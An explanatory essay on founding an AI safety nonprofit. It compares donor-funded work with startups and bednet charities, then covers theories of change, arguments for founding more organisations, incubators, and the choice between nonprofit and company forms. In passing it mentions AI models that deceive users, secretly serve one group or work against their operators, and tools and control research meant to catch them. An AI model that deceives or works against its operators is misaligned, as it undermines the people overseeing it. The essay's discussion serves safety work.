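# Founding an AI safety nonprofit: how it differs from founding a startup

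## What a startup learns from its customers and an AI safety nonprofit does not

An AI safety nonprofit is a donor-funded organisation that aims to lower the chance of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms that concern its founders include criminals using AI to design a pathogen, people losing control of systems more capable than they are and, at the extreme, human extinction. Some nonprofits do technical research, such as building tests of whether a model deceives its users. Others draft policy, campaign for laws or train people to enter the field.

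For the first few months, founding an AI safety nonprofit looks a lot like founding a company. Founders have to find a co-founder, raise money and pick a first project, and there is plenty of startup advice on all three. But that advice assumes they have customers. Startup founders can put a product on sale and find out within weeks whether anybody wants it. Founders of an AI safety nonprofit can't learn this from sales, because they give their work away and rely on donations. They also can't easily tell whether the work succeeded, because the event they are trying to prevent might never have happened anyway.

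### Revenue as a feedback signal

A feedback signal is an observation that a founder can use to decide whether to continue, because it arrives soon enough and depends enough on the work. Revenue is a good signal because in an ordinary sale the same person uses the product, judges it and pays for it. A shopkeeper who subscribes to accounting software at $30 a month has decided that it is worth at least that much. A refund request means the product fell short of what the seller promised. A renewal after a year is better evidence than the first sale, because the shopkeeper has used the software by then. The founder gets this evidence without having to design a test, and can't easily dispute it.

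Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup funder and adviser Y Combinator, built a method on what startups learn from their customers. In *Startup = Growth* (2012), he defined a startup as a company designed to grow fast and told founders to watch their weekly growth rate, preferably of revenue. He called 5–7% a week good and 10% exceptional, and said that if a company grows at only 1%, its founders probably haven't yet worked out what they are doing. Small differences in the rate compound. A company that earns $1,000 a month and grows 1% a week will earn $7,900 a month after four years, while one that grows 5% a week will earn $25 million a month.

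Graham's founders also use the number to make decisions, such as whether to hire another programmer or spend two days at a conference. For Graham, the right choice is whatever gets them to the target. Founders who keep changing the product to hit the target may end up with a different company from the one they planned, but Graham thinks it will almost certainly be better.

The Roots of Progress' essay *Organizational metabolism and the for-profit advantage* describes a business as two loops of money. In the "product loop", customers pay more than the product costs to make, which funds the next round of production. In the "return loop", investors put in capital and get back more. If customers stop buying, the product loop fails and the investors eventually leave too. Over time, sales determine whether the company grows or closes.

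### What changes when donors pay

In a charity, the donor pays and somebody else receives the service. The donor often learns about the results from the charity itself. At best, according to the same essay, evidence of good results brings in more donations, which then work as a substitute for sales. But donors also give because of a moving photograph, a charismatic director or the prestige of giving, and a charity that offers these may survive indefinitely even if it does no good. The recipients are unlikely to correct it. *Consider starting a for profit company instead*, a post on a forum for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, says that few people complain about bad service they got for free and that nonprofits "lack a natural kill function".

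Most charities do get some feedback. According to Candid's *How the Lack of Market Feedback Puts Foundations At Risk*, most nonprofits closely follow whether more or fewer people are using their services and whether they are attracting the money they need. Some nonprofits also have paying customers. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) reports that only 1,214 of the 6,093 hospitals in the United States are for-profit, and the nonprofit ones charge for their services like any other. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called such organisations "commercial" nonprofits, to distinguish them from "donative" ones that live on grants and gifts. AI safety nonprofits are donative, and the feedback an organisation gets depends more on who pays it than on its legal form.

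In 1980, Hansmann used the idea of contract failure to explain why people give money to organisations whose work they can't inspect. Markets work well when buyers can compare products, agree on terms and see whether the seller delivered. Otherwise, a profit-seeking seller can lower quality and keep the savings. Hansmann's standard case was the nursing home, where the resident may be too frail to judge the care or move elsewhere, and the insurer who pays for the care doesn't see it. The law lets a nonprofit earn a surplus but forbids it to distribute that surplus to owners. Its managers therefore gain less by cheating, so buyers who know they can't judge quality have a reason to prefer it. A donor who pays to help strangers on another continent is in much the same position as the insurer, or a worse one.

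Scholars have disputed this theory ever since. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that donors and customers need different things from an organisation and that contract failure properly applies only to donors. Hwang and Lund point to nonprofit foundations that control makers of beer, chocolate and car parts, products that any buyer can judge. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) challenges the theory's central claim by arguing that the nonprofit form is no reliable sign of quality, since managers who can't pocket the profit from shoddy work can still enjoy the leisure it allows.

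The more serious limit for AI safety, even if Hansmann was right, is that a ban on distributing profits protects donors from a founder who wants their money but not from one who is honest, works hard and is mistaken about what helps. No one else is in a good position to catch the mistake either. Hwang and Lund note that a nonprofit has no shareholders to vote its managers out, that the state attorneys general who officially supervise nonprofits generally lack the resources and incentives to do it carefully, and that donors may not watch closely enough.

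### A benefit that nobody can sell

A lower chance of an AI catastrophe is also a public good in the economist's sense, because people who don't pay can't be excluded from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Each person can therefore wait for others to pay, and an organisation that made the whole world slightly safer would have no one to charge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *X risks are a tragedies of the commons*, concluded that the market may undersupply reductions in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

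Many of the people who would benefit from an AI safety nonprofit's work are not yet born, and can't pay, vote or complain. But *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, an economics paper, finds that spending to mitigate the risk can be worthwhile for people alive now, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. So they have reason enough to pay, but the nonprofit has no way to charge them.

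Some safety work, such as building software that monitors a company's AI systems for misuse, does have buyers, and a founder with an idea like that has a case for starting a company instead.

### What a bednet charity can measure

Charities that hand out insecticide-treated bednets to prevent malaria also have no sales revenue from which to judge their work, yet they know a good deal about whether it succeeds. Comparing them with AI safety nonprofits shows which difficulties come from being a charity and which come from working on AI safety.

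The review *Insecticide treated nets preventing malaria* covers 23 trials. In the five that measured deaths, with about 200,000 participants, nets cut child mortality from all causes by 17%, saving 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. GiveWell, a group that researches which charities save the most lives per dollar, estimates in *Against Malaria Foundation* that buying and delivering a net costs under $5 in the countries it looked at.

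In August 2026 GiveWell announced its largest grant so far, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that the money will lead to the distribution of 92 million nets and avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 per death averted. GiveWell thinks that nobody would otherwise distribute 46 million of these nets, and that the children protected by the rest would have had nets anyway. The 46 million figure is more telling than the total because it measures counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation.

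Feedback also changed what GiveWell funded. The Against Malaria Foundation, which runs the programme, typically surveys households 9, 18 and 27 months after distributing nets. GiveWell found from a separate national health survey that more than 80% of infants slept under a net in the months after a campaign, about 50% after two years and about 20% after three. The nets were wearing out sooner than the schedule allowed for, so GiveWell funded campaigns every 24 months, instead of the country's usual 30, in up to five of the provinces where children are at higher risk.

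None of this evidence is as clear as a sales figure. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* describes an attempt to detect the effect on deaths in the Congo itself by comparing children born in the year after a campaign with children born just before it. Mortality was 16% lower among those born after, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so the result alone can't rule out zero effect. It is persuasive mainly because trials elsewhere had already found much the same thing.

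| | Software startup | Bednet charity | AI safety nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Customers | Donors | Donors |
| Who benefits | Customers | Families who sleep under the nets | Everyone, including people not yet born |
| How soon results show | Days or weeks | About nine months to three years | Use of the work: months or years. Effect on the risk: perhaps never |
| Is a trial possible? | Yes, cheaply, on users | Yes, with deaths as the outcome | On parts of the work, such as a course. Not on whether it prevents a catastrophe |
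| What failure costs | Investors' money, founders' years | Lives that the money could have saved elsewhere | Donors' money, skilled people's time, possibly a higher risk of catastrophe |

An AI safety nonprofit has no comparison group to show what would have happened without its work. If twenty years passed without an AI catastrophe, that alone would not show whether the organisation had prevented one, the danger had never been real, or the organisation had made matters slightly worse and the world had been lucky. Because such catastrophes would be rare, there would also be few events to count.

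The assumptions are also in dispute. People in malaria control agree that mosquitoes carry the parasite and that nets keep mosquitoes off, but well-informed people in AI safety disagree about how a catastrophe would come about, how likely it is, and whether a given piece of work lowers or raises the probability. *AI safety needs startups* (Mawby and Landes, 2026) drew a comment arguing that the faults of current AI slow companies down, and that when researchers find a better way to make models behave, companies can race harder at the same level of risk. A reply held that money and appeals to national security drive the race, and that safety research does little to justify it. If the commenter is right, some of the field's most admired research does harm, and a survey of households can't settle whether it does.

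A founder who moves from startups to AI safety can no longer use revenue as feedback, has to work from assumptions that experts dispute, and succeeds when the harm they worked to prevent doesn't happen. Only the first of these problems applies to a bednet charity, which can make up for much of it with careful measurement.

### Theories of change and proxy measures

Founders in this position usually write down a theory of change, which lists the steps by which they expect their work to lead to their goal and the assumption behind each step. For example, a group might build a test of whether an AI model can help a novice make a biological weapon, hoping that a frontier lab (a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that builds the most capable models) will run the test before releasing a model. If the model is dangerous, the lab must be willing to add safeguards or hold it back.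 The safeguards must work, and no rival must release something equally dangerous in the meantime. The group can find out within months whether a lab runs its test, but the later steps are slower and harder to observe, and the group can't control what rivals release.

Founders of AI safety nonprofits can't observe whether their work ultimately makes a catastrophe less likely, so they use proxy measures, which are countable earlier results such as citations or policies adopted. Startups use proxies too. Graham accepts active users in place of revenue for a company that isn't charging yet because, he argues, its later revenue will probably be a constant multiple of its users. The company can check that multiple once it starts charging. Nobody knows the multiple that connects citations to the probability of a catastrophe, and nonprofit founders will never be able to check it.

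### Where the contrast is weaker

Before a startup has revenue, it depends on its investors' belief. Most startups fail, and investors can be wrong about one for a long time; The Roots of Progress puts the horizon of venture capital at about a decade. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, warns founders not to treat a funding round as an achievement, and in *YC's Essential Startup Advice* (2017) he wrote that a company's valuation is not success, or even the probability of success. A startup founder who has just raised money has learned roughly what a nonprofit founder learns from a grant, that somebody found the case convincing. The difference comes later, when the startup has to sell something.

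Mawby and Landes argue that AI safety organisations can carry on for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers. Research that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing, whereas a company that can't sell its product fails publicly, so others can learn from it. Both have an interest in this conclusion, since Mawby is building an AI safety company and Landes works at BlueDot, which runs courses and an incubator week for founders. Their point about unnoticed failure still seems right, but it is less clear how far revenue solves the problem. Sales of a monitoring tool show that companies want it, but not whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

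Revenue can also reward harm. The Roots of Progress gives nutritional supplements as a probable example of a product that sells because buyers can't judge it, and Mawby and Landes concede that markets are "terrible at pricing safety". The most profitable version of a helpful product may also not be the one that helps people most. In a reply to *Consider starting a for profit company instead*, the chief technology officer of the charity Kaya Guides said that BetterHelp, an online therapy company, had almost doubled its prices in five years without any sign that the money went to counsellors or faster growth. The officer argued that investors push for higher prices once the number of users stops rising. Another participant doubted that such pressure does much damage, arguing that companies rarely change direction sharply once they operate at scale.

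### Which startup rules carry over

Y Combinator's best-known rule is to make something people want. An AI safety nonprofit also has users, though they don't pay, such as the lab engineer who might run its test, the legislative aide who might use its memo, or the student who might take its course. If they ignore the work, any theory of change that depends on them has failed at an early step. Ralston tells founders to talk to users constantly and prefers 10 customers with a burning problem to 1,000 with a passing annoyance. Both pieces of advice apply almost unchanged to a nonprofit, as does the practice of doing things by hand at first. Airbnb's founders photographed their early hosts' homes themselves and learned what hosts needed by talking to them. A group with a new safety test could sit with one engineering team and run it for them.

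Demand for an AI safety nonprofit's work doesn't show that the work improves safety. A lab may be delighted with a technique because it makes the product easier to sell. And some work is valuable because the people it affects don't want it. A company that faces a new legal duty to test its models is unlikely to be happy with the campaigners who got the law passed. The startup rule "make something people want" would mislead those campaigners, unless "people" means legislators and voters.

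The startup advice to "launch now" applies only partly to an AI safety nonprofit. Graham (2009) argued that founders haven't really started until they launch, because launching teaches them what they should have been building. This is good advice for a course, a newsletter or a draft report sent to a few critical readers, but bad advice when the first attempt can't be taken back. Details of how to get around a model's safeguards stay public once published, and a legislator who has acted on a badly argued memo may ignore the next one. A software company with a poor first version mostly annoys a few early users, while an AI safety nonprofit also has to consider downside risk, the chance that a project raises the probability of the harm it is meant to prevent.

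Ralston also advises founders to choose one or two metrics and judge nearly every task by its effect on them. This is useful when the metric is revenue but dangerous when it is a proxy. A research group that did whatever raised its citation count would drift towards fashionable topics, and nothing would stop it.

Ralston thinks that worrying about competitors in the first year or two is nearly always a bad idea, and this may be the startup rule that transfers worst to nonprofits. It makes sense for startups because customers choose between companies that build the same thing, and the founders' own investors bear most of the loss. When two nonprofits do the same work, often no customer is choosing between them, and both can keep drawing on the same donors and the same small supply of trained people. A founder who hasn't looked at what other groups are doing may do excellent work that one of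 them would have done anyway, with a counterfactual impact close to zero.

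## Deciding whether a new organisation is needed

A startup founder can test whether anybody needs a product by trying to sell it. Someone who wants to found an AI safety nonprofit has to ask people who is already working on the problem, why others aren't, and who would take it up if the nonprofit weren't founded. The answers are less reliable evidence of need than sales, but getting them takes only a few weeks of conversation.

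### Finding a problem that no one owns

Founders can look for gaps by comparing AI with older industries whose failures can hurt people. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, points out in *About Project Tailwind* that aviation has incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and finance has independent auditors. Until recently, AI had no equivalents.

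Funders and research groups also publish lists of what they think is missing. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a 2025 post by Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, estimates that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project behind them. Its examples include a better system for reporting AI incidents and technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty. *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), from the AI policy research group GovAI, suggests a new evaluator for models somewhat below the frontier. Many existing evaluators turn down requests to test these models, which suggests there is unmet demand.

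Alexandra Bos, who founded the incubator Catalyze, warns against settling on the first good idea. The method in Bos's *Deciding what project/org to start* borrows from Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that trains charity founders. A prospective founder writes a long list of ideas, scores each on several weighted criteria, researches the ten best, narrows them to three and picks one.

### Why no one is doing it, and who might

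Muehlhauser thinks most gaps persist because funders receive few promising applications to fill them. If so, most gaps need a capable founder. But a gap may also persist because other people tried the idea and gave up, decided that it would do more harm than good, or lacked something the new founder also lacks, such as access to a lab's unreleased models.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* strongly recommends that founders first talk to people who might already be working on the problem. Some will conclude that an existing group should start a new team, and Coefficient Giving wants to hear those proposals too. Those who still want to start a new organisation will have met the people whose help they need.

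Frontier labs are the hardest competitors to predict because they have money, engineers and early access to their own models, and they don't usually announce what they are building. The founders of Coordinal Research, who wanted to automate safety research, found that labs had built similar tools first. A founder can at least ask whether labs would profit from the work, and whether anyone would trust it if a lab did it. For example, any lab would benefit from tools that make researchers faster. An organisation that checks how much AI providers can see of their customers' data, as GovAI has proposed, would be safer from competition because a provider can't credibly audit itself.

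Governments have powers that no nonprofit has, but they often act late. GovAI also proposes a group that would quickly write draft standards, for example on how hard it should be to get around a model's safeguards. Companies could adopt them voluntarily, and governments could draw on them later. If a government would have written something similar two years later anyway, the nonprofit's counterfactual impact is two years of earlier use plus any improvement in quality, and the founder should judge the project on that.

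### The 2023 argument for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that AI safety needed more organisations, shortly after he started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He thought the field had far more capable people than jobs, which made it an exception to the normal rule that people should join an existing group, find a mentor and help it grow. He thought the applicants in Apollo's own hiring round could probably staff a handful of new groups. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places, where the lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting and the higher figure included those who might need up to six months and a decent mentor.

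Hobbhahn also thought that existing groups grew too slowly. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full time on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people and the Apollo programme 400,000, so if alignment is about as hard, the field would have to grow roughly a thousandfold. If transformative AI arrived around 2040, the field would have to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected it by 2033 or earlier and wanted much of the growth to happen before then, so he preferred tenfold every two years. He wrote that existing groups might grow tenfold in four years, but probably not in two. The comparison is loose, since nobody knows whether 100,000 people could solve alignment. The claim about unused talent is easier to check and matters more to the argument.

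He thinks little would be lost even if more than half of the new groups closed, because most of their staff would not otherwise have worked on AI safety and could take their skills elsewhere.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, the main funder, replied in the comments that it wanted to spend more and might fund some new organisations. But Cotra cautioned that readers who started one wouldn't necessarily find it easy to get Open Philanthropy's money, and was very uncertain about how to approach seeding new research groups. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, expected the fund to favour independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations, even if it doubled its fundraising.

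### Kidd's case for founders

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, argued in 2025 that the field undervalues founders. He says researchers and prolific writers get more status, so people who could build organisations do research instead or leave the field. Kidd also thinks AI risk tends to worry sceptical, cautious people, who don't usually start companies. He says grantmakers have made this worse by holding back young organisations, sometimes deliberately. He wants funders to ask explicitly for new organisations and career advisers to present founding as a standard option.

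Kidd's figures come from MATS. Applications from mentors are growing 120% a year and applications from would-be fellows 80%, but the number of deployed researchers is growing only 25%. After three years at those rates, there would be almost six times as many fellow applications but only about twice as many deployed researchers. Kidd would like the whole field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold.

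These rates show that interest is growing faster than the field can absorb it, but not how many of the extra applicants could do the work. GovAI's fellowship, for example, receives nearly 20,000 applications a year and accepts more than 100 people, but the number of rejections doesn't measure how many more jobs AI governance needs.

### Ideas, quality and managers

Some critics say the field lacks good research plans, not organisations. Hobbhahn answers that a new group doesn't need an original plan, because it can spend a year or so repeating or extending other people's work, or taking on projects that established groups want to hand over. Kidd names several areas that he thinks could absorb many more people, including AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. These arguments are a reasonable case for training more researchers but a weaker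 one for founding an organisation, because a group that relies on other people's ideas hasn't yet found a problem that no one has taken on.

Others worry that fast growth would lower the quality of the field's work. Kidd says he doesn't really understand this concern, since funders and selective programmes can keep their standards high whoever applies. But *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, says that only a tiny number of people can vet projects for the field's donors and find founders for new ones. Keeping standards high as the field grows would take up more of their time.

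People who can run an organisation are scarce too. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post had assumed that existing groups should just hire more, but changed their mind after people at several of them explained how hard it was to grow. This supports Hobbhahn's claim that existing groups can't absorb everyone, but it also counts against his remedy of starting new ones, since each needs its own director, operations staff and board. Hobbhahn thinks that people can learn to lead, and that trying and failing is better than not trying.

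From April 2020 to May 2021, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project tested ways to support new organisations concerned with the long-term future. Its organisers wrote in a comment on *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship* that they had found few people ready to found a substantial organisation straight away. The project closed because of staffing problems and doubts about its direction and value.

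Hobbhahn called his piece "certainly biased", and Kidd noted a conflict of interest as a founder. When Kidd gave money to Catalyze, he also disclosed, in a comment on Catalyze's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, that helping to create new organisations is part of MATS's plan and that funders may judge MATS by its alumni's achievements. These interests don't make them wrong, but most of their evidence comes from their own applicant pools.

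*Regranting in 2026* reports that Apollo has grown from eight people in 2023 to around forty and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. This supports Hobbhahn's decision to found Apollo more than it supports his general claim, because a well-known success is a poor guide to how the average new group will do.

### What changed by 2026

Coefficient Giving now recruits founders. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it sees it as "part of our jobs to help create" an organisation that it thinks should exist but doesn't. Its staff sometimes define the missing organisation, search for a suitable founder and persuade that person to take the money. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a public call for founders, supported by talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. Coefficient Giving thinks that many people, especially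 at frontier labs, could do more good by starting their own projects. It can afford to test that view, since its AI safety commitments are expected to exceed $1 billion for the year.

GovAI's entrepreneur-in-residence role, announced in July 2026, offers a salaried year and about $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders to someone who wants to start an organisation or an ambitious project. The resident also gets regular criticism from GovAI's researchers. By the end of the year, GovAI wants the resident to have either launched something or deliberately decided not to. The option not to launch matters because a founder living on a grant to start something has a strong incentive to go ahead.

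Enthusiasm for founding AI safety organisations is easy to find. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes how the organisers of a co-founding sprint in San Francisco heard that they had funding and decided to open about a week later, before they had designed the two-week programme. In the first two days they got five sign-ups, three of them spam. They then emailed likely candidates directly, filled 30 places and turned good people away. The sprint was due to start in early December, so nobody yet knows how many organisations will come out of it or whether they are needed.

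The new position also undermines part of Hobbhahn's argument. In 2023 he could say that a new group did little harm to the rest of the field because its staff would otherwise have had no job in it. Coefficient Giving now says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its grantees are hiring. If so, a new group takes its staff from other safety work, and the founder has to explain why they would do more good by moving. Both descriptions may be partly right, because beginners can struggle to find a first job while every group competes for the same experienced engineers and managers.

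### What incubators count as success

Incubators help people start organisations, usually by matching them with a co-founder, advising them and introducing them to funders. A founder would like to know how many of these organisations are still running after three years, but incubators in AI safety mostly report how many they launched and how much money those organisations raised.

Catalyze set targets before its pilot, which ran in the winter of 2024–25. It aimed for at least 30% of the organisations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, and for at least 60% of participants to find a co-founder they still worked with four months after the programme. Catalyze reports that the pilot drew over 200 applicants and incubated 11 organisations. It also reports that participants said the programme had either made founding possible or sped it up by 11 months on average. That average is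 based on participants' guesses about what they would have done otherwise.

The first sums were modest. Luthien, which builds AI control tools, raised nearly $190,000 within two months. Wiser Human, which studies threats from AI agents, had sought $400,000 and got $15,000 from Catalyze's seed funders. By March 2026 Catalyze had incubated about 15 organisations, and most had raised six- or seven-figure sums, according to a copy of its website in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. Six figures can mean as little as $100,000, so this doesn't show whether 30% reached $1 million. The number of organisations is also uncertain, because Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau led two separate ones when Catalyze introduced the original 11 but later became co-founders of Coordinal.

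Seldon Labs, which runs a programme for AI security companies, reports that its first batch raised over $10 million and won contracts with labs including xAI and Anthropic. When asked about Seldon's counterfactual impact, co-founder Esben Kran said it had blocked a predatory investor, made one company's funding round possible and been responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies. The $565,000 is less than 6% of the total raised. Kran has an interest in how Seldon's impact is judged, but his estimate is more informative than the $10 million figure, because the companies might have raised much of that money anyway.

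Halcyon Futures, which funds and incubates nonprofits and companies, reports the largest numbers. Its founder, Mike McCormick, claims in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* to have helped launch more than 20 organisations in two years and helped them raise over $300 million. The grants directory Granted AI puts the sum at over $350 million. One or two large companies could account for most of the money, and neither figure shows how many of the organisations are still operating.

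At the other extreme, a team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities spent a year choosing AI projects, developing the best into proposals and looking for founders. Ben Snodin, a member of the team, reported that it had run one project internally and hoped to launch another outside. Often the ideas needed only an existing organisation willing to take them on, not a new one.

### From joining a group to incorporating

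The smallest commitment is to join a group that already works on a related problem. Coefficient Giving suggests that people consider this if they can't commit considerable time to a new organisation over the coming years. Working there also lets a would-be founder see whether existing work leaves a gap.

Someone with a definite project can run it inside an existing organisation, which already has a payroll, a reputation and contacts. The Centre for Effective Altruism hired Agustín Covarrubias to expand its support for local AI safety groups and planned to spin the project off later. One reason for the spin-off was that many potential organisers have no link to effective altruism, so the host's name could put them off. A host may also change its priorities and drop the project.

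With a fiscal sponsor, a project can be largely independent without becoming a legal entity, so its founder has no charity to dissolve if it fails. The sponsor is an existing charity that receives the project's grants and handles payroll, accounting and legal compliance, usually for a share of the money. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $165,000 and $79,000 for two pieces of work by the Agent Foundations Field Network, and names Ashgro, Inc. as the charity to receive both. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for AI safety founders, lists other sponsors, including Beacon and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which works especially with university groups.

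Founders who incorporate become responsible for all of this, and they rarely need to incorporate early. Hobbhahn suggests that two to five people first work together for six months and part ways if it doesn't go well. Project Tailwind makes its first grants to people with no legal entity. It asks for a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor only at the next stage, where grants start at $2 million. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a six-month residency for founders who have already tested their plan with people who know the area. The residency provides desks, advice and introductions, but no funding or fiscal sponsorship.

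### Formation Research

The founder of Formation Research was finishing a master's degree in AI when they ticked a box at the end of a BlueDot course to say they wanted to start an organisation. The founder and Adam Jones, who led the course, began working on the risk that AI could help a small group take power. The founder settled on lock-in, the risk that such an arrangement becomes permanent, because it seemed highly neglected. BlueDot provided a small grant and eight weeks of incubation in a shared London office, which the founder used to work out what the organisation should do and to apply for longer-term funding.

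Solid progress took about nine months of full-time work. The founder spent only about 5% of that time, or some ten working days, on legal and administrative work, because Impact Ops, which does such work for charities, helped with the fiscal sponsorship, the later move to independence, the grants and the contracts.

As a partial substitute for sales, the founder also ended meetings by asking for a small commitment, such as five minutes of comments on a document by the following Friday. Compliments take no effort, but a busy researcher who sends comments on time has shown some interest. The founder asked a few people to act as unofficial trustees and meet every quarter, and some of them later joined the legal board.

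About a year and a half after putting up its first website, Formation Research still had no founding team. Its subject had changed from lock-in to secret loyalties, meaning AI systems that covertly serve one person or group. The change may well have been sensible. But researchers at Forethought, an existing organisation, had already thought about lock-in and helped the founder clarify the idea, so somebody might have done the original project there.

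### Evidence that should stop a founder

A founder should stop, or offer the idea to somebody else, if the conversations turn up any of the following:

- A capable group has already started the work, or has the staff and money to start it within a year.
- Frontier labs would profit from building the same thing, and outsiders would have no reason to distrust their version.
- People who tried the idea explain why they gave up, and the founder can't say what would be different this time.
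- None of the intended users will spend an hour on a draft or a trial.
- The best argument for the organisation is that talented people need jobs or that a funder has money to spend.
- The first hires would have to leave work that matters more.
- An existing group offers to host the project, and the founder's only objection is that they would rather run their own.

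## Choosing between a nonprofit, a company and a combination

A founder has to decide who will pay for the work and who, if anyone, will own the organisation. Manifund, which runs a platform where donors fund AI safety projects, thinks founders who want to do good choose the nonprofit form out of habit. It regards a company as another legal form for doing good, suited to work whose benefits can be sold to the people who want them. Its *Don't default to nonprofit* suggests asking who benefits from the work and whether any of them can pay. If some can, Manifund advises founders to consider taking the money, and to rely on donations only if nobody can.

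Many kinds of AI safety work have potential customers. Labs and other companies buy security tests and software that monitors AI agents. Governments hire consultants and evaluators, researchers subscribe to tools, and employers might pay for trained recruits. A nonprofit can charge all of these customers too. Manifund, a nonprofit, covers most of its costs with a 5% fee on donations made through its platform, so its income depends on donors and grantees finding the platform useful. A founder can therefore decide whether to charge separately from whether to have shareholders.

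### Manifund's case for companies

Some of the advantages Manifund claims for companies come from charging customers. Nonprofits typically wait 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds, while a company can see how its customers respond in days or even seconds.

Other advantages of a company come from being able to sell shares, which a nonprofit can't legally do. Money from investors lets a company hire people and build a product before it has earned anything. A company can also pay staff partly in shares, which helps it compete for engineers. And it can grow without persuading the field's few trusted grantmakers to fund it. Manifund expects AI safety funding to grow a hundredfold and doubts that the number of grantmakers can grow with it.

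A company with investors but no sales gets only the second set of advantages. It needs the trust of venture capitalists instead of grantmakers, which may or may not suit the project better. Manifund points out that Google started without a business model, but acknowledges that it had a product people wanted. Manifund thinks a founder with neither may be better off starting a nonprofit.

Manifund's exceptions cover much of what AI safety organisations do. Published research is a public good, so there is nothing to sell once everyone can read it. Advocacy has no revenue that tracks its success. A watchdog for AI labs probably shouldn't take their money. Work on behalf of those who can't pay, such as animals, is hard to turn into a business. Work that can't grow gains little from investors.

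### Checking the arithmetic

Donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, which gives nonprofits a financial advantage. Manifund gives the example of a donor who pays tax at 37%. Out of $100 of income, this donor could give $100 to a charity, or pay $37 in tax and give the remaining $63 to an organisation without charitable status. The charity receives about 59% more (1/(1 − 0.37) ≈ 1.59). At a tax rate of 24%, the gain is only 32%. A foundation gets no second deduction when it grants money that its donors have already deducted.

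Manifund weighs the deduction against a company's better chance of becoming large. If operating as a company adds a 10% chance of growing tenfold, and the organisation otherwise stays the size it would have been as a nonprofit, its expected size is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, or 90% more. Manifund calls this "worth way more" than the deduction, but 1.9 is only about 20% larger than the deduction's 1.59. The two would be equal if the added chance of tenfold growth were about 6.5%.

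The calculation also assumes that a company is no more likely to close than a nonprofit. If being a company also added a 30% chance of closing, the expected size would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.6, and the advantage would be gone.

All these figures measure size, in money or staff. The founder wants to lower the risk of catastrophe, and how far the risk falls depends on size multiplied by how much good each dollar does. With an expected size of 1.9 for the company and 1.59 for the nonprofit, the company lowers the risk more only if its average dollar does at least 84% as much good as the nonprofit's.

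More than half of the company's expected size comes from the one case in ten where it grows tenfold, so the comparison depends heavily on what the company would do after growing. Suppose it then mostly sold ordinary security products, and each dollar did a fifth as much for the founder's goal. The total would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.1, well below the nonprofit's 1.59. If growth led the company to make AI more dangerous, the tenfold case would lower the total.

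The comparison doesn't hold for some kinds of work. A group that writes one good technical standard may gain nothing from ten times the staff, and a group whose work nobody will buy doesn't have the extra 10% chance.

The sum also leaves out what funders would otherwise have done with the money. A venture capitalist's million dollars would probably have gone to an unrelated business, while a grantmaker's million might have paid for another safety project. A company can therefore be the better choice for the field even if it uses money somewhat less well.

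### What customers pay for

Opponents of the for-profit route accept that a company learns quickly from its customers, but worry that it learns the wrong things, because customers pay to solve problems they have now. A bank that uses AI agents wants to stop them from leaking account details or sending money to the wrong person. It has much less reason to pay to test whether a future model would deceive its operators, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

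A company that monitors AI agents might have three months of engineering time to spend on either a leak detector or the risk its founders set out to reduce. The leak detector will be easier to sell. If the company chooses it every quarter, it may become a good cybersecurity business that does little about that risk. Nonprofits also drift towards what their funders like, but funders in this field usually share the founder's aim, even when their judgement is wrong.

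The usual reply is that a tool has to be adopted to protect anyone. A nonprofit could spend two years on an excellent test of whether an AI agent can act without human help, then discover that no lab can fit the test into its release process. A company that had to sell the test would have found this out much sooner. On this view, many nonprofits have committed staff but change very little, which is hardly better than selling a partial solution.

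The reply is persuasive about tools, but a nonprofit can also check adoption, for example by counting the teams that still use its software after six months. Neither sales nor use shows that software would prevent a catastrophe, so the disagreement is about how much the product customers want overlaps with one that would. Software that records an agent's actions and blocks suspicious ones might catch both an ordinary leak and a model working against its operators. A filter for offensive language would be much less useful against such a model.

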